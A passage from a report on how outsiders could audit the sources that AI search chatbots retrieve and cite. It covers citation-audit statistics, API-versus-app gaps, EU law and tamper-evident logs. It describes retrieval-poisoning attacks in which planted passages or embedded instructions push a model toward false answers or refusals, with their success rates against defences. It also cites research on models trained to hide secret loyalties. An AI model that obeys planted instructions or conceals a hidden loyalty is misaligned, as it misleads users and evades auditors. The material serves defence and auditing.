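With five citations per answer and a correlation of 0.2, this comes to 1.8. Each sample then needs about 1,900 citations, or 380 answers. NewsGuard's 24 answers per chatbot would almost certainly be too few to detect a change of this size, but Allaham and Diakopoulos's 712 questions per chatbot would be enough.

The 380 answers should come from different questions, since repeated answers to one question tend to cite the same pages. Using the same questions in both samples helps, because any change in the citations then can't be due to different questions.

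The auditor should also name the outlet in advance. Yang's data included 1,795 news domains, so an auditor who tested all of them for a change at the 5% level could expect up to about 90 false alarms. Even a statistically significant rise may have an innocent cause, such as the outlet breaking a big story that month.

### Most cited websites have no rating

MBFC had ratings for only 9% to 29% of the domains in Zhang's audit, depending on the product, and for about 20% in Aral's. Yang had political ratings for outlets that received 98.6% of the news citations, but news made up only 9% of all citations. A new site like the Kalamazoo Beacon is unlikely to appear on any list of rated outlets, or even on the lists auditors use to recognise news sites. Audits that find AI products rarely cite low-quality news may therefore miss recently planted pages.

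Ratings also depend on the raters' judgement. Zhang's team converted MBFC's credibility scores to a scale from −10 to +10, on which Wikipedia scored −0.9. Gemini scored lowest for credibility, largely because 41% of its rated citations went to Wikipedia. Bing scored highest, but 28% of its rated results were links to bing.com, which has a high score.

Yang's ratings have a different weakness, because they measure who shares an outlet's links in the United States. They class *The Guardian* as centrist and RBC, a Russian business news site, as left-leaning, although Americans' sharing habits are weak evidence of a Russian outlet's politics.

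### What would a neutral mix of sources look like?

Yang found that, depending on the provider, 14.5% to 26.3% of news citations went to left-leaning outlets and 0.3% to 1.2% went to right-leaning ones. The rest went to the centre. He calls this a pronounced liberal bias, a description that holds if a neutral product would cite both sides equally.

Aral's team compared AI Overviews with ordinary search results for the same queries and found that the Overviews cited fewer left-leaning sources and more centrist and right-leaning ones. An AI product can show this shift and still cite mostly left-leaning and centrist outlets, because Google's and Bing's ordinary results also lean left on MBFC's scale, according to Zhang's team.

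The choice of baseline also matters when measuring how often chatbots cite state media. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes an audit of 12,542 responses from four chatbots, which the startup graded with its own AI model. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that 35% of the chatbots' answers on foreign policy cited state-controlled outlets. But when NPR and NewsGuard compared AI answers with ordinary search links, they found that both led to state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely similar rates.

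A political lean in the citations can come from the questions people ask, the pages available on the web or the operator. Yang adjusted for the subject and purpose of the questions in 9,098 English-language answers, and left-leaning outlets were still cited much more often. He concludes that the pattern comes mainly from the AI systems. But his adjustment can't account for how much each side publishes, or for which outlets let AI companies' crawlers read their pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research suggesting that reputable news sites block these crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. In NewsGuard's audit, left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more often.

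Repeating the same questions over time can rule out the first of these causes. Aral's team did this in 2024 and 2025, and the share of Covid queries that received an AI answer rose from 1% to 66%. Because the questions were the same, the rise must have come from a change in Google's policy or technology. The researchers link it to Donald Trump's January 2025 order against government efforts to limit misinformation online, and say the change happened "almost overnight". But they had only two snapshots, about ten months apart, and Google was expanding its AI answers on every subject, so their data can't show when or why the change happened.

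According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), no chatbot could give politically neutral answers that satisfied everyone, because left and right in the United States increasingly disagree about basic facts. Probably no list of neutral sources could satisfy everyone either. An auditor can avoid defining neutrality by looking for a sudden change in one product's citations, as in the sample-size example. This requires a record from before the change, and it would not catch a product whose operator had slanted it from launch.

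## Why auditors rarely inspect retrieval

A sudden change in a chatbot's citations is evidence that something happened, but finding out what requires access to the operator's index, ranking rules and source lists, which outside auditors rarely get to see. More money or patience would overcome some obstacles, but others depend on companies' permission or the law.

### What recent audits cover

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes how the company measured political bias in ChatGPT's written answers. OpenAI left out web search because it involves "separate systems for retrieval and source selection". Excluding search makes sense for isolating the model's own bias, but it means an operator could slant its source list without changing the score. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports that nobody outside OpenAI reviewed the evaluation.

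Research on hidden loyalties also focuses on the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, including secret loyalties to particular countries. An automated investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator used ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Some of the tools are designed to make a model reveal what it learned in training, and others read its internal activity.

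These tools would be little help in detecting a slanted index. The *AuditBench* models often disclosed their hidden behaviour when asked directly, until the researchers trained them not to. These disclosures suggest that the weights contained some information about the behaviour. A neutral model connected to a slanted index has no such information in its weights for the tools to find.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed model, presumably Grok 4, that consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. Users discovered this because they could see what Grok searched for. Finding the problem from the answers alone might have taken much longer.

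Researchers who study search-connected chatbots mostly record what users see. Zhang and colleagues counted only displayed citations, although they noted that a product may process other pages first. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) recorded more of the process by querying the products through their programming interfaces (APIs). They captured each product's search queries, the pages returned in order, and the pages cited. But they couldn't see the ranking rules or any pages that a filter had removed, so they couldn't tell whether a missing page had been blocked or had ranked too low.

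The Icelandic test of a public information service was an exception. Einarsson and colleagues could examine the curated corpus and vary the list of trusted domains because the university that ran the service wanted it checked.

None of the studies of commercial chatbots cited here examined a production index, ranking rules or a source list. These examples don't cover every system card and outside evaluation, and companies may commission audits that they never publish.

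### Random variation and drift

Chatbots often cite different pages when someone repeats a question. For *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sent the same sets of questions to three AI search products, both daily and at ten-minute intervals. Most of the cited pages had not changed between runs, so the variation came mainly from the products. In one sample of 200 questions about running gear, Tom's Guide received 9.5% of citations (95% confidence interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World 6.0% (4.0% to 8.0%). The intervals overlap, and it is unclear from this sample which site the product relied on more. Sielinski works for a company that sells services in this market, but academic researchers have found similar variation.

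In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT and Google's products 117 real shopping questions, three times each. ChatGPT cited an average of 2.65 different websites per question after one request and 5.56 after three. Someone who asked only once would have missed about half of those websites, and more requests would probably have revealed others.

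An auditor can deal with random variation by asking more questions and repeating them, but gradual change is harder. Chen and Koudas tracked daily answers to 651 questions about US home internet for 90 days. They divided the period into fortnights and measured how much of the variation in citations among pages on the same website was shared between two fortnights.

| Time between the two fortnights | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity |
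|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 40% | 47% | 22% |
| Ten weeks | 14% | 29% | 0% |

Within a fortnight, between 63% and 67% of the variation was repeatable. An auditor who tested ChatGPT in July and again in September would therefore find it citing quite different pages, even if nobody had changed a source list. These figures are for single pages and commercial questions. The combined share of citations going to all conservative news outlets, for example, would probably be steadier.

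The auditor also can't run new queries on July's index. Developers can sometimes keep using an older version of a model through an API, but chatbot companies don't seem to offer dated copies of their search indexes. An auditor who becomes suspicious in September has only the evidence from July that somebody happened to save.

A product can change while its model name stays the same. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) gave chatbots higher scores the more they validated pseudo-science. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored about 75 through the API and 72 on its website. By February 2026, the API score had hardly changed, but 13 of 15 answers on the website scored zero under the same model name. The study didn't test retrieval, but outsiders would find an unannounced change to a ranking rule at least as hard to identify.

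### The API and the consumer app

Auditors often test a model through its API because they can choose the exact version and send thousands of questions cheaply. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes chat interfaces as difficult and costly to study. But most people use chat interfaces, and the sources they see there often differ from those in API tests.

In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions from two safety benchmarks to ChatGPT's website and to the API version of the same model, three times each. With search switched on, only 4% of the pages and 7% of the domains that either one cited for a question were cited by both.

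Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each shopping question to the API a fraction of a second after the website had answered. They measured

overlap = domains cited by both / domains cited by either

The average overlap between the website and the API was 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. Random variation explains only some of the difference. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question had an overlap of 26.0% on the website and 37.9% through the API, both more than twice ChatGPT's overlap between the website and the API. The researchers don't know what caused the rest of the difference, because they could not confirm that the website and the API used the same model.

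*Sources of Truth* (2026) found a much wider gap when it compared chatbots and APIs on mental health questions. OpenAI's API model ran searches for only about half the questions and cited 31 domains in the whole audit, while ChatGPT cited 641 in English alone. An auditor who used the API to describe ChatGPT's sources would have been badly wrong.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports similar problems in tests unrelated to sources. It also cites evidence that the same prompt can produce different responses through an API and in real users' sessions, because chatbots personalise their answers.

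Auditors inspecting retrieval face a tradeoff between testing the API and testing the consumer app. OpenAI's API returns the list of pages a search found, while the app displays only some of them. But most people use the app, and an operator could slant only the app, which an audit through the API would miss.

Auditors also have to test different locations and personal histories. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues questioned the ChatGPT and Gemini websites through home internet connections in the Netherlands, with a new browser profile each time. This made the results easier to compare, but they covered only users in one country with no history. A test like this would miss an operator that favoured certain sources only for users in one US state, or only for people whose saved memories suggested that they were undecided voters.

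### Pages retrieved but not cited

Citation audits count the pages that a chatbot displays, but a search usually returns more. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, compared citations with search logs for 13,929 answers from March and April 2025. Their figures are medians, while those of Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, from September 2026, are averages:

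| Product | Pages in the search log | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Sonar models, 2025 | 10 | 5 |
| Gemini, 2025 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4o with search, 2025 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenAI's API, 2026 | 37.4 | 3.2 |

Strauss and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o's perfect match came from OpenAI trimming its logs to the pages the model cited, rather than from good practice. One clue was that 7% of GPT-4o's citations weren't in its logs. The 2026 figure makes their suspicion more plausible, although the models and questions were different. OpenAI now appears to disclose much more to developers, while Google's API still doesn't provide a separate list of the pages its search returned.

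In the 2026 test, answers cited an average of 9.5% of the pages that OpenAI's search returned. The uncited pages may also have affected the answers. The model could have based its overall judgement on several of them and cited a more respectable page for a single fact. An operator could hide a slant by using favoured pages to influence the answer and keeping them out of the citations.

Retrieval has a large effect on what a chatbot cites. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved. Retrieval, the least visible step, explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages on the same website, while properties that anyone can check by opening a page, such as its length and structure, explained 2.8%.

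Even the full search results wouldn't explain every answer. In the same study, 46% of ChatGPT's brand mentions had no supporting page, so the names probably came from the model's training. Auditors who want to explain a favourable answer need to examine both the index and the model.

### Who owns the index, and what auditors are hired to do

An operator might be unable to open its retrieval system to an auditor even if it wanted to. If it rents a search index, the index's owner decides who may inspect the index, and that owner may have dozens of other customers. The owner may also know nothing about the operator's settings. Perplexity, for example, couldn't say for certain whether Truth Social had limited Truth Search AI's sources. A complete audit of that chatbot would have required both companies to cooperate.

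Outsiders can't be sure which company's search index a chatbot uses. Zhang and colleagues, who collected answers in the summer of 2025, thought that ChatGPT's citations probably reflected its reliance on Bing. A year later, Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's searches rarely returned the same pages as Google or Bing. OpenAI may have changed suppliers, but ChatGPT also rewrites each question before searching, which would produce different results even from the same index.

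The way organisations commission audits is another obstacle. A model is convenient to test because its developer can freeze it and give an evaluator access for a few weeks. Researchers can also share models, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, so that others can repeat the work. A live search index changes every day, and its owner is unlikely to give anyone a copy. An evaluator hired to find out whether a new model is dangerous also has little reason to ask which newspapers a product will search after release.

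Encarnación and colleagues argue that the difficulty of testing chat interfaces distorts research, because evaluators study what they can measure and treat it as a substitute for what people use. The same probably applies to retrieval. A researcher who wants to publish on hidden loyalties can train one into an open-weight model and control every detail, but can't do the same with Google's index.

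### Terms of service and scraping

Auditors usually have to automate their tests of the consumer app, but companies' terms of service commonly prohibit automated data collection. A company that objects can block the auditor's accounts and might take legal action. Even a small risk of a lawsuit may deter a non-profit or a university's lawyers.

In a recent study, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used a modified browser-testing tool and rotated their requests among home internet addresses. Encarnación and colleagues also changed addresses, and spaced out their requests to avoid burdening the service. They defended their audit by arguing that researchers had no official access to chat interfaces, so outside testing was one of the few methods available. These methods were reasonable for public-interest research, but they resemble a spammer's, so a company's automatic defences may treat researchers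 and spammers alike.

### What EU law reaches

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that develop general-purpose models. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* says that OpenAI's duties may include risk management, transparency and technical documentation, depending on how the law classifies its models. These rules don't address retrieval slanting well. An operator that edits a source list hasn't changed the model, so the edit probably wouldn't require new documentation. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model may not have these duties.

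The Digital Services Act (DSA) is more promising because it regulates services. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that it was the first AI chatbot designated. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so the main duties don't apply yet.

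Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain most of the new powers in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* describes the Commission's own powers.

| Who | What the DSA provides |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Must assess risks from the design of its service and "related systems", including risks to elections and media pluralism |
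| An outside auditor | Checks each year whether OpenAI's assessment and safeguards are adequate |
| Vetted researchers | Can request data for research on those risks |
| Other researchers, including those at non-profits | Have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface |
| The Commission | Can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems, where applicable |

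Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the law's focus on how algorithms amplify and curate content applies directly to how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. They had been exploring ways to designate ChatGPT since 2023, so they have some stake in this broad reading, but it is a natural reading for a search engine. AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted-researcher access to study whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by reducing clicks to news sites. The study doesn't examine whether an index favours someone, but it shows that researchers can use this route to investigate AI answers.

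The yearly audit will check OpenAI's risk assessment, but if that assessment discusses source selection only in general terms, the auditor might have little reason to open a source list. Researchers and OpenAI may also disagree about what is "publicly accessible", since most chatbot answers don't exist until somebody asks a question. A right to collect public data may not include a right to send 10,000 questions. The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, so Vermeulen and Lemoine can only argue that the rest of the chatbot counts as a related system.

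The threshold also leaves out small products. Truth Search AI is one of the best-documented cases of an operator slanting its sources, but Truth Social is far too small to qualify. Most chatbots that companies and public bodies build on private documents would not qualify either.

US law seems to offer less. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, deals with catastrophic risks, such as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over a billion dollars of damage. A one-sided source list wouldn't normally cause harm on that scale.

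### Do operators need to keep retrieval secret?

The best reason for secrecy is that published ranking rules would help manipulators. A GEO company that knew the weight of each page feature could adjust its clients' pages until they ranked first. Even with only a list of favoured websites, it would know where to buy articles. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues acknowledge that their own measurements could help companies seeking more visibility in AI answers. They published anyway, because consumer protection and independent auditing depend on knowing how commercial information reaches people.

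Secrecy offers limited protection, because manipulators can already learn a lot by experiment. Chen and Koudas compared pages on the same website and found that a page received 15.5% more citations when its best paragraph matched users' questions one standard deviation more closely. Blocks of frequently asked questions, which GEO advisers often recommend, had no clear effect. Anyone can now read these results, and the Hanover Institute was already writing its headlines as questions. The exact weights and the signals that an operator uses to detect spam probably most deserve protection, since those would be harder to work out from outside.

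None of this is a good argument against confidential access. An auditor could read the ranking rules under a non-disclosure agreement and publish only a conclusion, from which a spammer would learn almost nothing. The auditor might leak the rules or also work for a GEO company, but an operator can reduce those risks by choosing auditors carefully, letting them work only on its own computers and recording what they open. Banks and defence contractors show auditors confidential material under similar conditions.

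Operators also have legitimate worries about privacy and contracts. Search logs contain people's private questions, sometimes about their health or politics, and contracts with publishers or index suppliers may restrict what an operator can share. Privacy is a good reason to remove or limit the logs, but a list of blocked domains contains no personal data. Contracts are a more serious obstacle for existing products, although an operator could ask for audit rights in its next negotiation with a supplier.

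The DSA takes a similar approach to trade secrets. Article 40 lets a company ask for changes to a vetted researcher's data request that would expose confidential information, but the company must then propose another way to provide suitable data. Under a separate EU law, the Digital Markets Act, the Commission decided in July 2026 that Google must share search data with rivals. Search Engine Journal notes that chatbots with search functions can qualify to receive the data. That decision concerns competition and doesn't give auditors access to Google's ranking rules. But if a company can safely share search data with its competitors, it should be able to let a few auditors read a source list.

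## Safeguards and tests that inspect retrieval directly

Reading a source list would help an auditor catch an operator that slants its own chatbot, but it wouldn't reveal a page that an outsider has planted on a permitted website. Nearly all defences against planted pages assume that the operator is honest and that most of the retrieved pages are genuine, so they wouldn't catch an operator that slants its own sources.

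### Filtering out planted passages

An operator can try to remove planted passages before they reach the model. A perplexity filter, for instance, drops any passage to whose wording a language model assigns a low probability. Zhang and colleagues tested this filter and six other defences in their 2025 benchmark. The table shows how often four of the attacks succeeded on the Natural Questions set.

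| What the planted texts do | No defence | Perplexity filter | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support a false answer (PoisonedRAG) | 62% | 60% | 31% | 5% |
| Present the correct answer as outdated (CorruptRAG, rewritten version) | 88% | 89% | 26% | 4% |
| Instruct the model to give a false answer | 94% | 94% | 28% | 3% |
| Instruct the model to refuse the question | 85% | 85% | 53% | 1% |

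The perplexity filter made almost no difference, probably because a language model can write planted texts that read as fluently as genuine ones. The last row matters because a refusal would keep a scandal out of a chatbot's answers as well as a false story would. RobustRAG still let through more than half of the attacks in that row.

TrustRAG, which combines filtering with changes to the rest of the system, did best. But Zhang and colleagues also ran the defences on 14 other question sets and concluded that even TrustRAG only partly mitigates the attacks. It may also make ordinary answers worse. One attack in the benchmark, Phantom, failed completely against the undefended system, so its results roughly show how much a defence lowers accuracy when an attack has no effect. Accuracy was 99% with no defence, 84% with RobustRAG and 82% with TrustRAG.

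An operator can also add more correct passages to the corpus. On the most heavily expanded version of Natural Questions, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 3% of the time and the rewritten CorruptRAG attack succeeded 20% of the time. This doesn't help with data voids, where there are no correct passages to add, and users have to trust whoever chooses the extra passages.

### Answering from each passage separately and voting

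RobustRAG limits the influence of planted passages that get past a filter. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had a model answer each question ten times, reading a different passage each time, and then combined the answers.

For a multiple-choice question, the system takes a vote. Someone who alters a passage can take one vote from the leading answer and give it to the runner-up, so altering *a* passages can't change the winner as long as

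v₁ − v₂ > 2a

where v₁ and v₂ are the votes for the leading answer and the runner-up. Suppose ten passages split 7 to 3. If an attacker alters one of the seven, the vote becomes 6 to 4 and the winner stays the same. Altering two can produce a 5 to 5 tie, and altering three can reverse the result.

Votes are harder to count when the model writes its own answers, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. The model then writes a final answer from the most common keywords, without seeing the passages again.

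When one of the ten retrieved passages was planted, RobustRAG cut the success rate of attacks on short questions from up to 97% to at most 15%. For between 26% and 38% of those questions, the answer would provably stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in that passage. This guarantee disappears when five of the ten passages are planted. RobustRAG did worse in Zhang's benchmark, probably because PoisonedRAG's texts filled nearly all of the top five retrieval results.

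RobustRAG made answers 1.16 to 3.65 times slower. An operator can install it without anyone's permission, but its users have to trust the search engine, because the researchers assume an attacker can't take over most of the top results.

The vote offers no protection against an operator who selects all ten passages. If all ten favour the same politician, the vote is 10 to 0, and by the formula, altering four of them could not overturn it. The vote would then preserve the operator's slant even if an occasional passage was unbiased.

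### Checking passages for contradictions

Reducing answers to keywords loses detail, especially in long answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each passage separately, but uses those answers to decide which passages to keep. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, which takes 45 comparisons for ten passages. The system keeps the largest group of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, and the chatbot answers from the full text of those passages. If two groups are equally large, the system keeps the one with higher-ranked passages.

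The researchers tested this with GPT-4o-mini and ten passages, one of which contained planted instructions. The first three columns show accuracy on Natural Questions. The last shows the quality of longer biographies without an attack, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | No attack | Planted passage ranked first | Planted passage ranked tenth | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% | 81.0 |
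| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% | 61.2 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% | 80.1 |

ReliabilityRAG kept nearly all of the undefended system's quality and resisted the attack slightly better than RobustRAG. But it works only if planted passages lead to answers that contradict the honest ones. The model that detects contradictions was right about 91% of the time on an ordinary test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. True but one-sided passages, like those on aspartame, may not contradict anything, in which case the check would not remove them. It also couldn't restore a missing passage.

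The two teams disagree about whether search rank is evidence of reliability. Xiang and colleagues ignore rank because attackers can manipulate it. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent more than two decades making high ranks hard to fake. Their argument is reasonable for well-covered subjects, but Thomas Germain's hot-dog page reached several chatbots within a day because it had no competition. Relying on rank also gives the operator more power, since a ranking boost would decide some of the ties.

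*PRA-RAG* (2026) describes a newer method that compares embeddings of passage combinations instead of written answers. It retrieves slightly more passages than it needs, samples different combinations of them, and selects one whose embedding is close to those of most of the others. This method also assumes that only a limited number of passages are planted.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

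Tracing tools look for the passages responsible for an answer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, present one called TRACE. For every token in a retrieved document, it calculates

influence = ‖∂ log P(y | x) / ∂xᵢ‖

where x is the document as a series of embeddings, xᵢ is the embedding of the i-th token, and y is the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". A token has high influence if a small change to its embedding would greatly change how likely the model is to produce that phrase.

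TRACE then looks for influential words that recur in at least four of the five retrieved documents. If it finds any, it repeats the calculation with those words in place of the phrase. It then raises an alarm if influential words again recur in at least three documents. At these settings, it detected 88% of PoisonedRAG's attacks, with a 13% false-alarm rate. It also identified at least part of the attacker's chosen answer about 81% of the time.

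TRACE can't distinguish a real consensus from a manufactured one, because honest sources also repeat each other when something is true. The researchers assembled 17 sets of genuine documents in which at least three passages supported the correct answer, and the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. TRACE can also miss a single planted document, and CorruptRAG is designed to need only one.

TRACE's false alarms would be a serious problem in a busy product. If ten in every 10,000 questions retrieved poisoned documents, TRACE would catch about nine of them and raise about 1,300 false alarms. The researchers therefore recommend it as a first screen before a closer check. TRACE also requires the model's weights, so an operator that rents its model through an API couldn't use it.

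An earlier tool, RAGForensics, works after someone notices a suspicious answer. It uses a language model to identify which of the retrieved texts support that answer. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, it detected 85% to 99% of attacks and took roughly 5 to 17 seconds per question, compared with 1 to 9 for TRACE. An investigator can use it only if the operator kept a record of the retrieved texts or can retrieve them again.

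The researchers tested all these defences on systems they had built themselves, not on running commercial products.

### Records that an operator could keep

An operator that slants its own chatbot has no reason to install defences against slanting. Outsiders would need records of its choice of sources, or permission to inspect them.

| Safeguard | Access needed | Main cost | How it can fail | Who must be trusted |
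|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published source list | None | Spammers learn which sites to target | The list omits ranking boosts or the choice of embedding model | The operator |
| Change log | The log, in public or in confidence | Staff time for each entry | The operator leaves out a change | The operator |
| Tamper-evident record | Published fingerprints, and the full record if there is a dispute | Low for settings, high for copies of a web index | The record was false from the start | The operator, and whoever stores the fingerprints |
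| Retained retrieval logs | Logs with personal details removed | Storage and privacy protection | The operator keeps only harmless examples | Whoever chooses the sample |
| Confidential inspection | Settings, code and staff | Weeks of an expert's time | The operator shows the inspector a clean copy | The inspector |

A useful source list would name the allowed and blocked websites and give the size of any ranking boost. A dated change log would help expose an operator that favoured a politician for three weeks and then restored the old settings.

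An operator could rewrite the log afterwards, so the entries need protection. One method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the text changes. For each new entry, the operator calculates

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, entryₜ)

where H is the hash function, hₜ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and hₜ is the new one. It then publishes hₜ. Anyone who later obtains the log can repeat the calculation, and if the operator has altered an old entry, every later fingerprint will fail to match. The published fingerprints don't reveal the ranking rules. Web browsers already rely on similar public logs to catch wrongly issued security certificates for websites.

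The same method works for the documents in a closed corpus. A live web index is much harder to preserve, because an auditor would need copies of the pages as well as their fingerprints. A retrieval log that records only addresses and scores would take less storage. At 100 bytes per page and 40 pages per answer, a million answers would take up about four gigabytes. The log should also identify the settings in force and include pages that a filter removed.

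An inspector could choose logged questions at random, rerun them with the recorded settings and a saved copy of the pages, and check that the same pages rank highest. This would make it harder for an operator to show the inspector one set of rules and use another.

Operators have tried parts of this. xAI has made its system prompt public, and OpenAI's API provides lists of search results. Public audits of commercial chatbots have mostly been done without access to change logs or a preserved index, although companies may well keep such records internally.

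### The index-swap test

Records can reveal what an operator changed, but not how much it affected the answers. An index-swap test measures the effect by asking the same model the same questions with two different indexes. One is the index the public uses, and the other is a reference index. If graders score each answer from 0 (opposed to a politician) to 2 (supportive), without knowing which index produced it, then

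effect of retrieval = average score with the deployed index − average score with the reference index

The model, its instructions and its search queries have to be the same in both runs, so that any consistent difference must come from retrieval. The auditor should also run the deployed index twice, as *FlippedRAG* did with its clean corpus, to measure how much answers vary by chance.

The test doesn't need to be very large. If the difference between a question's two scores has a standard deviation of 0.6, then 200 questions give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of

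2.8 × 0.6 / √200 ≈ 0.12

That is 6% of the scale, about a quarter of the average shift in *FlippedRAG*. The 0.6 is a guess, so an auditor would have to measure it in a pilot test.

The test can't establish which of the two indexes is slanted, so the choice of reference matters a great deal.

| Reference index | What a difference would show | Whose judgement it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed index without the operator's source lists and boosts | The effect of those settings | The index owner's, which may already be slanted |
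| A copy from before a suspected change | The effect of changes since then | The operator's at the earlier date |
| Another company's index | That the two companies' sources differ | The other company's |
| A list of approved sources | How far the chatbot departs from that list | Whoever wrote the list |

NewsGuard already has a list that could serve as the last kind of reference. In June 2026, it launched NewsGuard AI, a chatbot that draws only on 12,000 sources its journalists have rated as reliable (NewsGuard, 2026). Users can look up the ratings, which makes its source selection unusually open. But using the list as the reference would make NewsGuard the judge of every other chatbot, and it has financial ties to the outlets it rates. It will pay half of the chatbot's revenue to the publishers the chatbot cites, and some publishers will also earn half of the subscription fees from readers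 they introduce. These payments don't show that the ratings are biased.

The first two references are better for detecting an operator's slant because nobody has to define a neutral mix of sources. But they can't detect a slant already present in the index the operator rents, or one the product has had since launch.

Lewis's and Kim's teams swapped indexes or retrievers in the laboratory. The Icelandic researchers came closest to doing this with a real service when they gave one Gemini model a curated corpus and then the open web. A full test of a commercial chatbot needs the operator's cooperation, but the operator could connect the auditor to a cleaner index than the one the public uses. The auditor could check for this by asking the public website the same questions at the same time, although normal variation in citations would hide all but a large difference.

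### Removing or relabelling one source

An auditor can test a single source without replacing the index by comparing answers when a website is allowed with answers when it is blocked. This removal test could show whether Allyvia affected Perplexity's answer about military cooperation with Israel. The auditor would need about 385 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in "yes" answers from 60% to 50%.

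Outsiders can run this test through an API that accepts a list of blocked websites, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's do. It costs little beyond the fees for the answers, but the results may not apply to the consumer app. Removing a page lets another into the top-k, so the test compares the page with its replacement. If ten websites carry the same article, blocking one may change nothing, so the auditor would have to block all ten.

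A relabelling test keeps the text but changes the publisher's name, which separates the influence of the publisher's reputation from that of the content. Khan and colleagues did this in the laboratory by swapping outlets' names between articles. In a deployed chatbot, the auditor would have to edit the retrieved passages before the chatbot uses them to answer, which only the operator can allow. Neither test proves slanting, since a good source should influence answers too.

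### Source labels and sponsors' names

Source labels give readers information missing from the chatbot's answer. In May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) extended its browser add-on to ChatGPT and Gemini, where it shows a trust score beside each source they cite. TASS, the Russian state news agency, scores 15 out of 100 and carries a warning to "proceed with maximum caution".

The add-on costs $4.95 a month and isn't part of either chatbot. In a February 2026 Pew survey cited by Novaknown, 13% of US adults said they got news from chatbots. Probably only a few of them will pay for ratings, and those who do are likely to be wary already. Built-in labels would reach everyone, but the operator would then choose the rating company. In Epstein's search experiments, labels on slanted results weakened the effect on voters but didn't remove it. Those labels identified the candidate a page favoured, so the result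 may not apply to reliability scores.

New websites can also appear faster than anyone can investigate them. Novaknown reports that the web address of the Alaska Independent, a partisan site that looks like a local newspaper, was registered on 30 May 2026. Ten weeks later, on 7 August, a local newspaper reported who was behind it. Labels cover only the cited pages, which may be a small part of what the model read. An operator could also choose only highly rated articles that favour one politician, so that every link behind a one-sided answer had a good score.

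A sponsor's name is easier to agree on than a score. An operator could use the US register of foreign agents to mark passages in its index, and the chatbot's software could then print the sponsor's name beside each link. Leaving the model to name sponsors is unreliable, as Drop Site's questions about Paxpoint showed.

This would cost little, since the register is public, but somebody would have to match its entries to web addresses and keep them up to date. Readers would have to trust the operator to apply the labels evenly. The main gap is sponsors who don't register, such as whoever is behind the Pravda network or the Kalamazoo Beacon. Readers would see a sponsor's name only beside pages whose publishers had obeyed the disclosure law.
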